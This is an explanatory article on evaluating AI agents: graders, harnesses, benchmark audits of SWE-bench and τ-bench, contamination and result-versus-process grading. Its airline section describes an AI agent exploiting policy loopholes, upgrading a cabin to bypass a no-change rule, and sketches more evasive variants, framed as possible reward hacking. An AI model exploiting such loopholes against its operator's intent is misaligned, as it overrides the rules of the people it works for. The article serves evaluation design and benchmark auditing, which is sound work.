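# Designing evaluations for AI agents: grading results and transcripts, and keeping test suites valid

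## What does an evaluation of an AI agent consist of?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools to act with. To evaluate an agent, someone sets it a task in a controlled copy of the environment it would work in, lets it run, and scores what it did. Researchers and AI companies use public sets of tasks to compare models, and product teams use private sets to check their own agents.

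### From one answer to many steps

Tests of earlier language models usually consisted of a prompt, a single response and a rule for scoring the response. In a multiple-choice exam, the simplest case, the model produces one letter without changing anything else, and a program compares the letter with the answer key.

An agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. A coding agent might open a file, edit it, run the program, read the error message and edit the file a second time. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that early mistakes can spread and compound, because each action changes the environment in which the next one takes place. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100 and can never repair a mistake, it will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37 times in 100 (0.99 to the power of 100). Real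 agents notice and undo some of their mistakes, so this is not a forecast, but it shows why competence at single steps is a poor guide to competence at long tasks. Tasks can be so long that an average attempt in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of extended software projects, uses 27.2 million tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one).

Long tasks also have many right solutions. Two programmers can fix the same bug in different files, and two travel agents can search for flights in a different order and end up with the same ticket. A grader that compared an agent's steps with a reference solution would reject good work along with bad. Much of designing an agent evaluation is finding something to check that all good attempts have in common and bad ones lack.

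### One booking, taken apart

Anthropic explains the vocabulary with the example of an agent that books flights, to which this paragraph adds a few invented details. A customer asks for the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Denver on 3 June, charged to the card on file. The *task* consists of that instruction, a starting environment and the criteria for success. The environment is a copy of the airline's database, with flights, fares and the customer's profile, but no reservation yet. The criteria are that there is one reservation, on the right flight, charged to the right card. One attempt at the task is a *trial*. Evaluators usually run several trials of the same task because a model's output varies from run to run.

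During the trial the agent searches, compares fares, calls the booking tool and writes to the customer. The *transcript* is the full record of the trial, including the model's written reasoning, every tool call and every result; some writers call it a trace or a trajectory. Near the end, the agent says, "Your flight has been booked." The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends, in this case whether the reservation exists in the database. Usually the message and the database agree. They differ if, say, the booking tool returned an error and the agent carried on regardless, or if the agent booked the flight on 4 June. A grader who read only the closing message would wrongly pass both trials.

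The *grader* is whatever scores the trial. Here a few lines of code are enough to look up the reservation and check the flight, the date and the card. A grader can accept a wrong solution, which is a *false pass*, or reject a correct one, which is a *false fail*. One safeguard is a *reference solution*, which the designer knows to be correct, such as a list of tool calls that produces exactly the right booking. If the grader rejects it, there is a fault in the task or the grader.

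An evaluation also uses two pieces of software with confusingly similar names. The *agent harness*, or scaffold, turns a model into an agent. It passes the instruction and a list of tools to the model, carries out any tool call the model returns, adds the result to the conversation and repeats this until the model stops. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are well-known agent harnesses for programming. The *evaluation harness* runs outside the agent. It resets the database before each trial, starts the agent, saves the transcript, applies the grader and adds up the results. A *suite* is a set of tasks that people run and report together, and a *benchmark* is a published suite. The airline's suite might hold forty tasks on bookings, changes and refunds.

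### Why a score belongs to a model and its harness together

An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness, though people tend to attribute it to the model alone. The model can see and do only what the harness allows. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts that mainstream harnesses now share: a main loop, a component that assembles the standing instructions that precede the user's request, a set of tools, a way to hand subtasks to other agents, and a routine that compresses the history when it gets too long for the model. Any of these can determine whether a trial succeeds. If the compression drops the customer's choice of card, the booking agent may well charge the wrong one, and a more capable model in the same harness could make the same mistake.

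OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) provides an early measure of how much the harness can affect an agent's score. On a reduced version of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, the same model, GPT-4, solved about ten times as many tasks in the best harness on the public leaderboard as in the worst. The worst was an early design built around retrieving relevant text for the model, so part of the gap probably reflects the difference between a fuller agent and a more rudimentary system.

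For this reason Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports results on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, for combinations of model and agent. The command that starts a Terminal-Bench run also specifies the agent harness and the model separately. Someone who wants to compare models can hold the harness fixed. The benchmark's developers wrote a deliberately simple, neutral harness for this purpose, called Terminus, whose only tool is a terminal window into which the model sends keystrokes. A product team needs to test the particular harness its customers will use, and Anthropic advises that the agent in the test should work in roughly the same way as the agent in production. A public score from a different harness gives the team at best a rough idea of how its own agent will perform.

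### Code, model judges and people

Code is the natural grader when a program can check success directly, such as by looking up a row in a database or running a test. It is fast and cheap, and its results are easy to reproduce. Its main weakness is brittleness, because a check written for one form of answer can fail a valid answer in another form.

A *model judge* is a language model that scores a trial, usually with a written rubric. It can assess qualities that are hard to check with a script, such as whether an agent explained a refund clearly or whether a research report covers the important facts. However, its scores may change from one run to the next. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) adds that the evaluation inherits the judge's biases and failures, so a team has to compare a model judge with human graders before relying on it.

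Human experts are the best judges of quality in difficult or subjective cases, but they are slow and expensive, and few teams could have them read every trial after every product change. El Filali and Bedar write that teams mainly use expert judgments to calibrate or validate graders that scale better.

Many evaluations combine several kinds of grader. In an example from Anthropic, a customer-service agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks the outcome by confirming that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. It also checks the transcript to confirm that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A model judge reads the transcript for empathy and a clear explanation. The designer must also decide how to combine the results, for example by requiring every grader to pass the trial or a weighted total to reach a threshold.

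### The benchmarks that recur

Much of what researchers know about evaluating agents comes from a few public benchmarks, and differences in their designs affect what can go wrong.

*SWE-bench* tests whether an agent can repair real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Behind each task is an issue (a bug report or a request for a feature) that a developer has already resolved with a change to the code. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before that change, and has to edit the code. The evaluation harness then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen:

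- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and must start passing. They check that the agent has resolved the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests already pass on the old code and must keep passing. They check that the edit has not broken anything else.

In an example from OpenAI, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test calls the function on that expression and checks the answer, so the agent's edit does not have to resemble the developer's.

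*SWE-bench Verified* contains 500 of these tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem.

*SWE-bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has the same kind of tests but new and larger tasks. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, some of which are private codebases that the data company Scale AI bought from startups. The average reference solution changes 107 lines of code across about four files. Human writers added a list of requirements to each task and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. Scale AI published 731 tasks and kept the rest private.

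The original *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has a company policy document and tools for reading and changing the database of a shop or an airline. The designers worded the customer's instructions so that policy allows only one correct final database. Code compares the actual database with the correct one and checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed, so the agent can pass with many different conversations. Sierra, the company that created the benchmark, later released *𝜏³-Bench*, which adds spoken calls and a bank's support desk with 698 internal documents. There are now 375 text tasks in four domains (airline, retail, telecom and banking), according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* listing.

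*Terminal-Bench* tests agents on command-line tasks, such as building the Linux kernel from source code or training a machine-learning model. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of an instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment that anyone can recreate), a set of tests and a reference solution. The benchmark was first released in May 2025, and *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) announced harder tasks and a new evaluation harness, Harbor, that November. In version 3.0, the agent works in one container, and Harbor copies the agent's files to another, where the tests run. By then, tasks called for files as varied as database snapshots, formal proofs, engineering drawings and musical scores. Version 4.0 allows eight hours per task, and because the developers now revise the benchmark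 continuously, a score means little without its version number.

*Agents' Last Exam* goes furthest beyond software, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields ranging from agriculture to law. Sun and colleagues gathered the tasks by asking professionals for projects they had already completed at work. The agent gets a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the input files and the professional software, and saves its work to an output folder. It cannot access the reference files. Scripts do most of the scoring, often by comparing the output with those files. In the minority of tasks that a script cannot score, a model judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions. About nine tenths of the tasks are private, and the public ones come in three tiers of difficulty.

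### Decisions that rest on the scores

El Filali and Bedar observe that evaluation results directly affect whether an organisation deploys a system, withdraws it or lets it act with more autonomy. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance on testing models and agents, also lists procurement among the decisions that good evaluation reports should inform. A team that already has a product must decide whether to switch each time a new model comes out. Anthropic reports that teams with their own evaluation suite can assess a new model and upgrade in days, while teams without one face weeks of testing. The same suite helps with smaller changes. Descript, whose agent edits videos, regularly runs one suite to measure quality and another to catch things that used to work and no longer do.

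Developers also use scores to judge risk. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of how far its models could act autonomously, as part of its Preparedness Framework for tracking catastrophic risks. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but El Filali and Bedar note that the Act offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain.

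Which kind of grading error matters more depends on the decision. False passes matter more to a company about to put a booking agent in front of customers, since each one hides a failure that a customer may run into later. In a risk assessment, false fails are more dangerous because they make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI re-examined SWE-bench out of this concern, because some of its tasks were hard or impossible to solve and the benchmark therefore understated what the models could do.

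## What makes a task fair, and where should tasks come from?

When software developers screened SWE-bench for OpenAI in 2024, they rejected 68.3% of the tasks they read. They found 38.3% of the issue descriptions too vague and thought the tests might reject a valid solution in 61.1% of tasks; many tasks had both faults. OpenAI says this screening, which let any one reviewer veto a task, was probably overzealous. Even so, most of the tasks made poor tests of an agent, although they came from popular projects and each had a genuine bug report or request, a fix that the project had adopted, and tests that the fix passed.

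### Criteria for a fair task

Anthropic calls a task good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. The experts should also be able to pass the task themselves. "Find the customer a good flight to Denver" falls short of this standard, because one travel agent would accept a cheap ticket with a stop in Chicago and another would not. "Book the cheapest direct flight on 3 June" leaves them little to disagree about. Rubrics for model judges need the same precision, since a vague rubric produces inconsistent scores.

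The instruction must also make clear everything the grader checks. Anthropic describes a fault found in an audit of Terminal-Bench. A task requires the agent to write a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check only one particular path. An agent can therefore fail with a perfect script because it saved the file in a different sensible place.

METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found a similar fault in its own benchmark. Several tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. According to Anthropic, models such as Claude lost marks for following the instruction, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. A missing file path penalises agents more or less at random, but METR's error favoured the less obedient models, so it could have changed the models' ranking.

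A task can be clear without stating every requirement. A programmer who joins a project learns many of its conventions by reading the code, and an agent can do the same. A requirement is clear enough if a competent person in the agent's position could find it out. Nobody could work out the Terminal-Bench file path if nothing in the environment pointed to it.

A passing reference solution is only weak evidence that a task is fair, because designers often write the tests around that solution. It will then pass even if the tests reject every other correct approach. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 coding tasks with a fuller set of checks. Each reference solution must score 1.0, and both the untouched code and a change that does nothing must score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with sample solutions that the grader must classify correctly. Some are alternatives to the reference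 solution, which can expose tests that are too strict, and others are lazy or adversarial, which can expose tests that are too lenient.

### When every trial fails

If a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the model. An agent with a 5% chance of passing a task would fail 100 independent trials in a row about 0.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 100), so 100 failures are strong evidence against even a slight ability to pass. Either the task is beyond the agent, or something other than ability is in the way, such as a missing file or a test that no reasonable solution satisfies. The second explanation is usually more likely, because frontier agents now succeed at least occasionally on most tasks of ordinary difficulty.

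For the same reason, keeping only the hardest tasks can raise the share of broken tasks in a benchmark. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks are broken, and that an agent always fails those 50 and 5% of the 950 sound ones. If the benchmark keeps only the tasks the agent always fails, it will have about 98 tasks, and about half of them will be broken, compared with 5% of the candidates.

Low scores that are well above zero can have the same cause. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. The model scored 95% after these faults were fixed and it was run in a less restrictive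 harness. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from the harness.

A high pass rate doesn't raise the same suspicion. If a task's tests are so lenient that half-finished work passes, agents appear to be good at the task, and the designer has to read some passing solutions to discover that the tests are too lenient.

### Starting a private suite

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Product teams often put off building a suite because they think they need hundreds. Early in development, a single change to an agent tends to have a large effect, which a small suite can detect. In a suite of 30 tasks, each task accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the score, so a team would notice a change that breaks a fifth of them. A team refining a mature agent will need more tasks, and harder ones.

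The bug tracker and the support queue are good sources of tasks. Suppose a customer complains that the airline's agent booked a flight for 4 June instead of 3 June. The team can recreate the database as it stood, reuse the customer's request as the instruction, and have the grader check for a single reservation on the right date. If there are many complaints, the team can start with those that affect users most. But users mainly report severe problems, so a suite built only from complaints would leave out ordinary requests that the agent handles well today but might handle badly after the next update. The checks that developers already do by hand before each release help fill this gap.

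Writing tasks also forces a team to decide what it wants. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how to handle an unusual case, such as a customer who cancels an hour after the deadline. They have to agree before they can write the success criteria. A team that waits until the product is live has to infer the criteria from what the system already does. Anthropic encourages product managers, salespeople and customer-support staff to contribute tasks too, because they are closest to the users.

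A suite also needs cases where the agent should hold back. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that call for a search, such as "What's the weather?", and questions that the model should answer from its own knowledge, such as "Who founded Apple?". If the suite had only the first kind, an agent that searched for everything would get a perfect score, and a team tuning its agent to the suite would push it toward doing so. If half the questions were of the second kind, the same agent would score 50%. Anthropic needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests to find the right balance between searching too often and too rarely. Similarly, the airline's suite would pair refunds that the policy allows with refunds that it forbids.

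### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

A team that writes its own tasks can ask the author what a task meant, which isn't possible with public benchmarks built from old code changes. OpenAI has twice audited one of these benchmarks in detail.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised.

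They found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict and required implementation details that the instruction did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instruction left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

One task, from the Python code checker Pylint, has overly strict tests. The issue is a request to show Python's type hints in the diagrams that Pylint draws. The tests import `get_annotation`, a helper function that the developer who made the original change happened to write and that the issue doesn't mention. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails as soon as the tests try to load.

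The example of an unstated feature comes from the algebra library SymPy. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds the whole numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *p* divides *a*, then 0 is a solution, which the function missed. The instruction describes only this bug, but the original developer fixed two other issues in the same change, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug described in the instruction but failed on the other two issues.

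The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it deliberately chose because a strong model had trouble with them. Unfair tests are concentrated among such tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, and that is a minimum because nobody re-examined the other 362. Tasks that o3 passed every time are unlikely to have tests that are too strict, but they could well have tests that are too lenient, which an audit of tasks the model struggled with could hardly detect.

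If all 82 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored more than 83.6%. But Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0%, according to a list of developers' reported scores kept by Morph, a company that sells access to AI models. Assuming Anthropic ran all 500 tasks, the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have guessed some unstated requirements from the style of the surrounding code. Its training data may also have included the answers.

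### Evidence of contamination

Contamination is a model's exposure, during training, to a benchmark's tasks or solutions. In 2024, OpenAI warned that it was likely for SWE-bench, whose tasks come from public code that model developers also use for training. The company first noticed signs of it in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction does not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". The model could have learned this without seeing the benchmark, because Django's release notes mention the parameter.

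OpenAI searched more widely for contamination by using GPT-5 to question other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, original fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reproduce details of the task from training. It could reword its questions, change the other model's standing instructions or supply the opening words of the reply, and it adapted its approach to earlier replies. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information specific to the task the reply contained. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, a second judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI's researchers manually reviewed the examples they published.

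All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given a short piece of one Django issue and reproduced, word for word, the new condition that the developers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the source code of the astronomy library Astropy, along with the four lines that the fix had changed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the fix for another Django task from little more than its identifier.

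This is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall. It also says that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, again without a figure. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites an earlier study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older sets of short programming exercises. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the exercises most and least similar to their training data. Exercises that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier, so exposure might not account for the whole gap.

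Contamination does the most damage when tests are also unfair. A model that remembers the Pylint fix passes easily, but one that has never seen it has no particular reason to name its function `get_annotation`, so the more exposed model looks like the better programmer. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure and stopped reporting scores on it. It advised people who publish test data to password-protect it, and asked developers to filter their training data strictly for canary strings, unique markers that benchmark authors put in their files for this purpose.

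### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent contamination by taking the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share their own source code. They expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data. This seems to have worked only partly. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both added footnotes to their SWE-bench Pro scores in 2026 acknowledging signs of memorisation.

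The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes the procedure. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed:

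- In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and explore the project's code, which helped them tell a real omission from an ambiguity that a careful reader could resolve. A researcher then made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
- In the second, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

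OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which is between the two results. Unlike the February figure, this rate covers the whole public set. It could be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

The reviewers sorted the defects into four kinds:

- *Overly strict tests* demand details that the instruction does not specify, as in the Pylint task.
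- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer, as in the SymPy task.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, in which the instruction calls for one space and the hidden test expects two.

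Low-coverage tests cause false passes, and the other defects mostly cause false fails. The errors therefore partly cancel out in the overall score, but by an unknown amount for any particular model. The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage. The engineers thought it was the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, while the agents thought so in only 4.1%. By the engineers' count, roughly another quarter of the tasks have faults that tend to reject correct work. An agent that failed all of those would score about 75% at most, so the record of 80.3% must include some passes that came from luck, memory, or good guesses about what the tests required.

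OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it and did not name a successor. It had an interest in the matter. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the announcement coincided with the release of a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's previous model had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in one independent index, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. Ganhotra complains that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's verdicts on individual tasks because it never released them, although in 2024 it had published all its reviewers' annotations. Still, the retraction was awkward for OpenAI, and Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, had already reported in May that SWE-bench Pro's tests often misgraded solutions.

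Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro, does not appear to have replied to the audit directly. In October its page about the benchmark did not mention the audit and still described the public tasks as "contamination-resistant by design". But Scale released a second version on 22 September with 642 validated public tasks, according to Morph. If all of these come from the original 731, Scale removed 89, far fewer than the 200 or 249 that OpenAI's reviewers considered broken, so it must have repaired the others or judged them sound. Scale reports that all 642 reference solutions pass, but this does not show that the tasks are fair, because a reference solution can pass tests so strict that they reject other correct solutions.

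### Why old tests grade new solutions badly

Both benchmarks take their tests from the project's history, and OpenAI traces many of the faults to this choice. Developers who add tests along with a code change are checking their own solution, so the tests can refer to its function names and exact messages. The developers have no reason to allow for someone else solving the problem differently.

A task from the original SWE-bench shows how much such a test can differ from what the issue asks for. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. An agent might reasonably make the setting work, but the developers chose to phase it out and agreed on the wording of a warning message while discussing the change. The test requires that exact message, but the agent sees only the user's report, so it has almost no chance of passing.

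Old tests can also be too lenient. In an active project, other developers usually review a change before accepting it, so a thin set of tests may be good enough. A benchmark reuses the tests without that review, so it can pass incorrect code that a reviewer might have caught.

The requirements and function names that Deng and colleagues added to their instructions make strict tests fairer, but they also make the instructions less like what a user would write. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* shows one SWE-bench Pro instruction with 6,008 characters and about 39 names from the code. Snorkel prefers short instructions that read like a message to a colleague. Its grader includes an agent that follows recipes from human experts to write tests suited to each submitted solution, whatever its functions are called. However, the grading model's mistakes can now affect the results.

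Another option is to write new tests, and OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experienced developers build from scratch. In Pigott's benchmark, a practising engineer writes a new request for an existing public project, along with a reference solution and a grader. The typical request is only 148 words long, while the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects set the grading criteria based on what they would accept into their own code. These criteria can include expectations that the instruction doesn't state, which is fair as long as the agent can discover them in the project.

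### Public sources and private authors

OpenAI gives GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, as an example of the alternative. Experts in each field write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

Tasks from public code history take much less work to collect, since a program can gather thousands of them, and they record problems that real developers had to solve. But checking the tasks offsets some of the saved work. OpenAI's 2024 screening needed three reviews for each of 1,699 tasks. The February audit added at least six for each of 138 tasks, and the July audit added five for each of 286, bringing the total to more than 7,300 expert reviews. After these reviews, OpenAI no longer favours the benchmark whose screening it paid for, and the other benchmark needed a second version.

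Private tasks cost more to obtain, so there are usually fewer of them. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from real companies and covers work such as billing, tax calculations and moving customers to a new system. The tasks are very realistic, and neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so each one is worth ten percentage points, and together they can represent only a small part of what software engineers do.

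Scores do tend to be lower on private code. When Deng and colleagues first compared the two parts of SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of those from startups' private code, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. They took this as a sign that private code more realistically measures how well a model handles unfamiliar work, but the comparison can't rule out that the startups' tasks are simply harder. Pigott's approach avoids part of the problem because the request is new. A model may have seen the public project in training, but there is no old fix for it to remember.

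Keeping tasks private also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults, as they could with the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Ganhotra's example is OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which reported that the model scored 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for its predecessor. The announcement did not describe the tasks or how anyone had vetted them, and included no results for other companies' models. Readers therefore cannot tell whether those tasks have the same defects that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

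Some benchmarks publish a sample of their tasks and keep the rest private. Pigott released 24 tasks, with their graders, and withheld 76. Scale withheld 858 SWE-bench Pro tasks in addition to the 276 from startups. Outsiders can then judge the quality of the sample, and a model that does much better on the published tasks than on the hidden ones has probably seen the published ones. This comparison works only if the two groups are equally difficult and come from the same kind of source. SWE-bench Pro's public and startup tasks don't meet that condition.

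Ganhotra would go further and require an audit trail with every published score, including scores on companies' internal benchmarks. The audit trail would list the results of any manual review, the hidden requirements in the tests and the steps taken against leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, it would also include a separate score for that part. Contamination is less of a risk for a product team with a private suite, since its tasks come from its own bug reports. But no outsider will ever audit those tasks, so the only independent reviewer may be a colleague who did not write them.

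## Should an agent be graded on its result or on how it got there?

SWE-bench and τ-bench mainly grade the result, which is the finished code in SWE-bench and the final database in τ-bench, so an agent can pass using any method that produces the right result. A grader can instead read the transcript and check the agent's steps, and will often give a different grade.

Suppose a customer of an online shop has sent back one of two lamps and wants the $40 refunded. Under the shop's policy, the agent must confirm the customer's identity before it pays out. The designer's reference solution makes five tool calls: it confirms the identity, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. Four trials turn out differently:

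- *Clean:* The agent reads the refund policy first, then confirms the customer's identity, looks up the order, refunds $40 and sends a confirmation.
- *Unverified:* The agent refunds $40 without confirming the customer's identity. The customer happens to be genuine.
- *Overpaid:* The agent makes the same five calls as the reference solution, in the same order, but refunds both lamps, for $80.
- *Unverified and overpaid:* The agent skips the identity check and refunds $80.

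Here is what four possible graders would report:

| Trial | Correct refund in the database | Identity check before the refund | Same tools in the same order as the reference | Correct refund and identity check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Unverified | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Overpaid | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Unverified and overpaid | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

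The database check passes the unverified trial, although the agent would have treated a stranger who knew the order number the same way. The identity check on its own passes a trial that cost the shop an extra $40. The grader that compares tool sequences does worst, because it passes only the overpaid trial. It fails the clean trial because the agent read the policy earlier than the designer expected, even though this made no difference.

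### The case for grading results

Anthropic usually prefers to grade what an agent produced rather than check that it made particular tool calls in the right order. It describes checking the calls as a common instinct among designers, but has found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer did not anticipate. Even in the refund task, which needs only five calls, the clean trial departs from the reference. A task with hundreds of calls leaves far more room for harmless differences.

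Sequence checks can also break when an agent's tools change. If a new tool returns the customer's profile and the order in one call, every agent that uses it will fail a test written for two calls. A check for a $40 refund on the right order will still work.

But a result check is only as good as the designer's list of acceptable results. Although it will pass an agent that takes a surprising route to an expected result, it will fail one that reaches a defensible result the designer didn't list.

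### The airline loophole

Claude Opus 4.5 produced the second kind of surprise on τ²-bench, the second version of Sierra's customer-service benchmark. In one scenario, a distressed customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The airline does not allow this, so the benchmark counts refusal as the correct response. But the airline's policy lets any passenger change cabin, and lets passengers in other cabins change flights, so the model planned to upgrade the customer, at extra cost, and then change the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

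Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". The customer gets the new flight, and the policy explicitly permits each step. The model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and safety, is more ambivalent and describes the behaviour as exploiting loopholes, even when this conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. Some versions are harder to defend than the one in the announcement. The model could move the customer back to a cheaper cabin after changing the flight, or cancel the booking and make a new one on the grounds that this was not a "modification".

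Whether this was a success depends partly on whose interests the agent should serve. The customer was better off, but the agent works for the airline, which presumably sells basic economy cheaply because passengers cannot change their plans. The model also expressed sympathy in its reasoning ("This is heartbreaking", in a case involving a death in the family), and an airline might worry that customers would learn to invent such stories. The announcement acknowledges that in other contexts, finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, which means exploiting a rule or objective in a way its author did not intend.

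AI models disagree about the case too. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Opus 4.5 leaned towards helping the customer when asked about it afterwards, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline. A task that careful readers disagree about does not meet Anthropic's own standard, which is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict. The simplest fix is to clarify the policy. When Anthropic added wording that made clear the airline wanted to prevent any path to a modification, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loophole.

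Anthropic's guide to evaluations cites the episode as a creative solution that did not pass a fixed test. The episode does not show that grading results is better than grading steps, because τ²-bench was grading the result. Its designers expected the flight to stay the same, but the agent's solution would have changed it.

Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline tasks, which dealt with the loopholes and several other faults. On the original, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0%. On the corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%, a gap of about ten points. Anthropic does not report how much of the gain came from dealing with the loopholes, and it was correcting a test of its own models. Still, Sierra later accepted several fixes to its benchmark from Anthropic, along with others from Amazon.

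### What a correct result can hide

The unverified refund is invented, but researchers have found many real trials like it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four trials per task. GPT-5 then served as the model judge. It read each transcript together with the company's policy and the correct answer, and gave a pass or fail on each of six criteria:

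- *Policy compliance:* The agent's actions followed the company's rules.
- *Policy faithfulness:* What it told the customer about the rules was true.
- *Execution consistency:* It did what it claimed to have done.
- *Data faithfulness:* It correctly reported prices, dates and other facts from its tools.
- *Intent adherence:* It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- *Question fulfilment:* It answered every direct question or explained why it could not.

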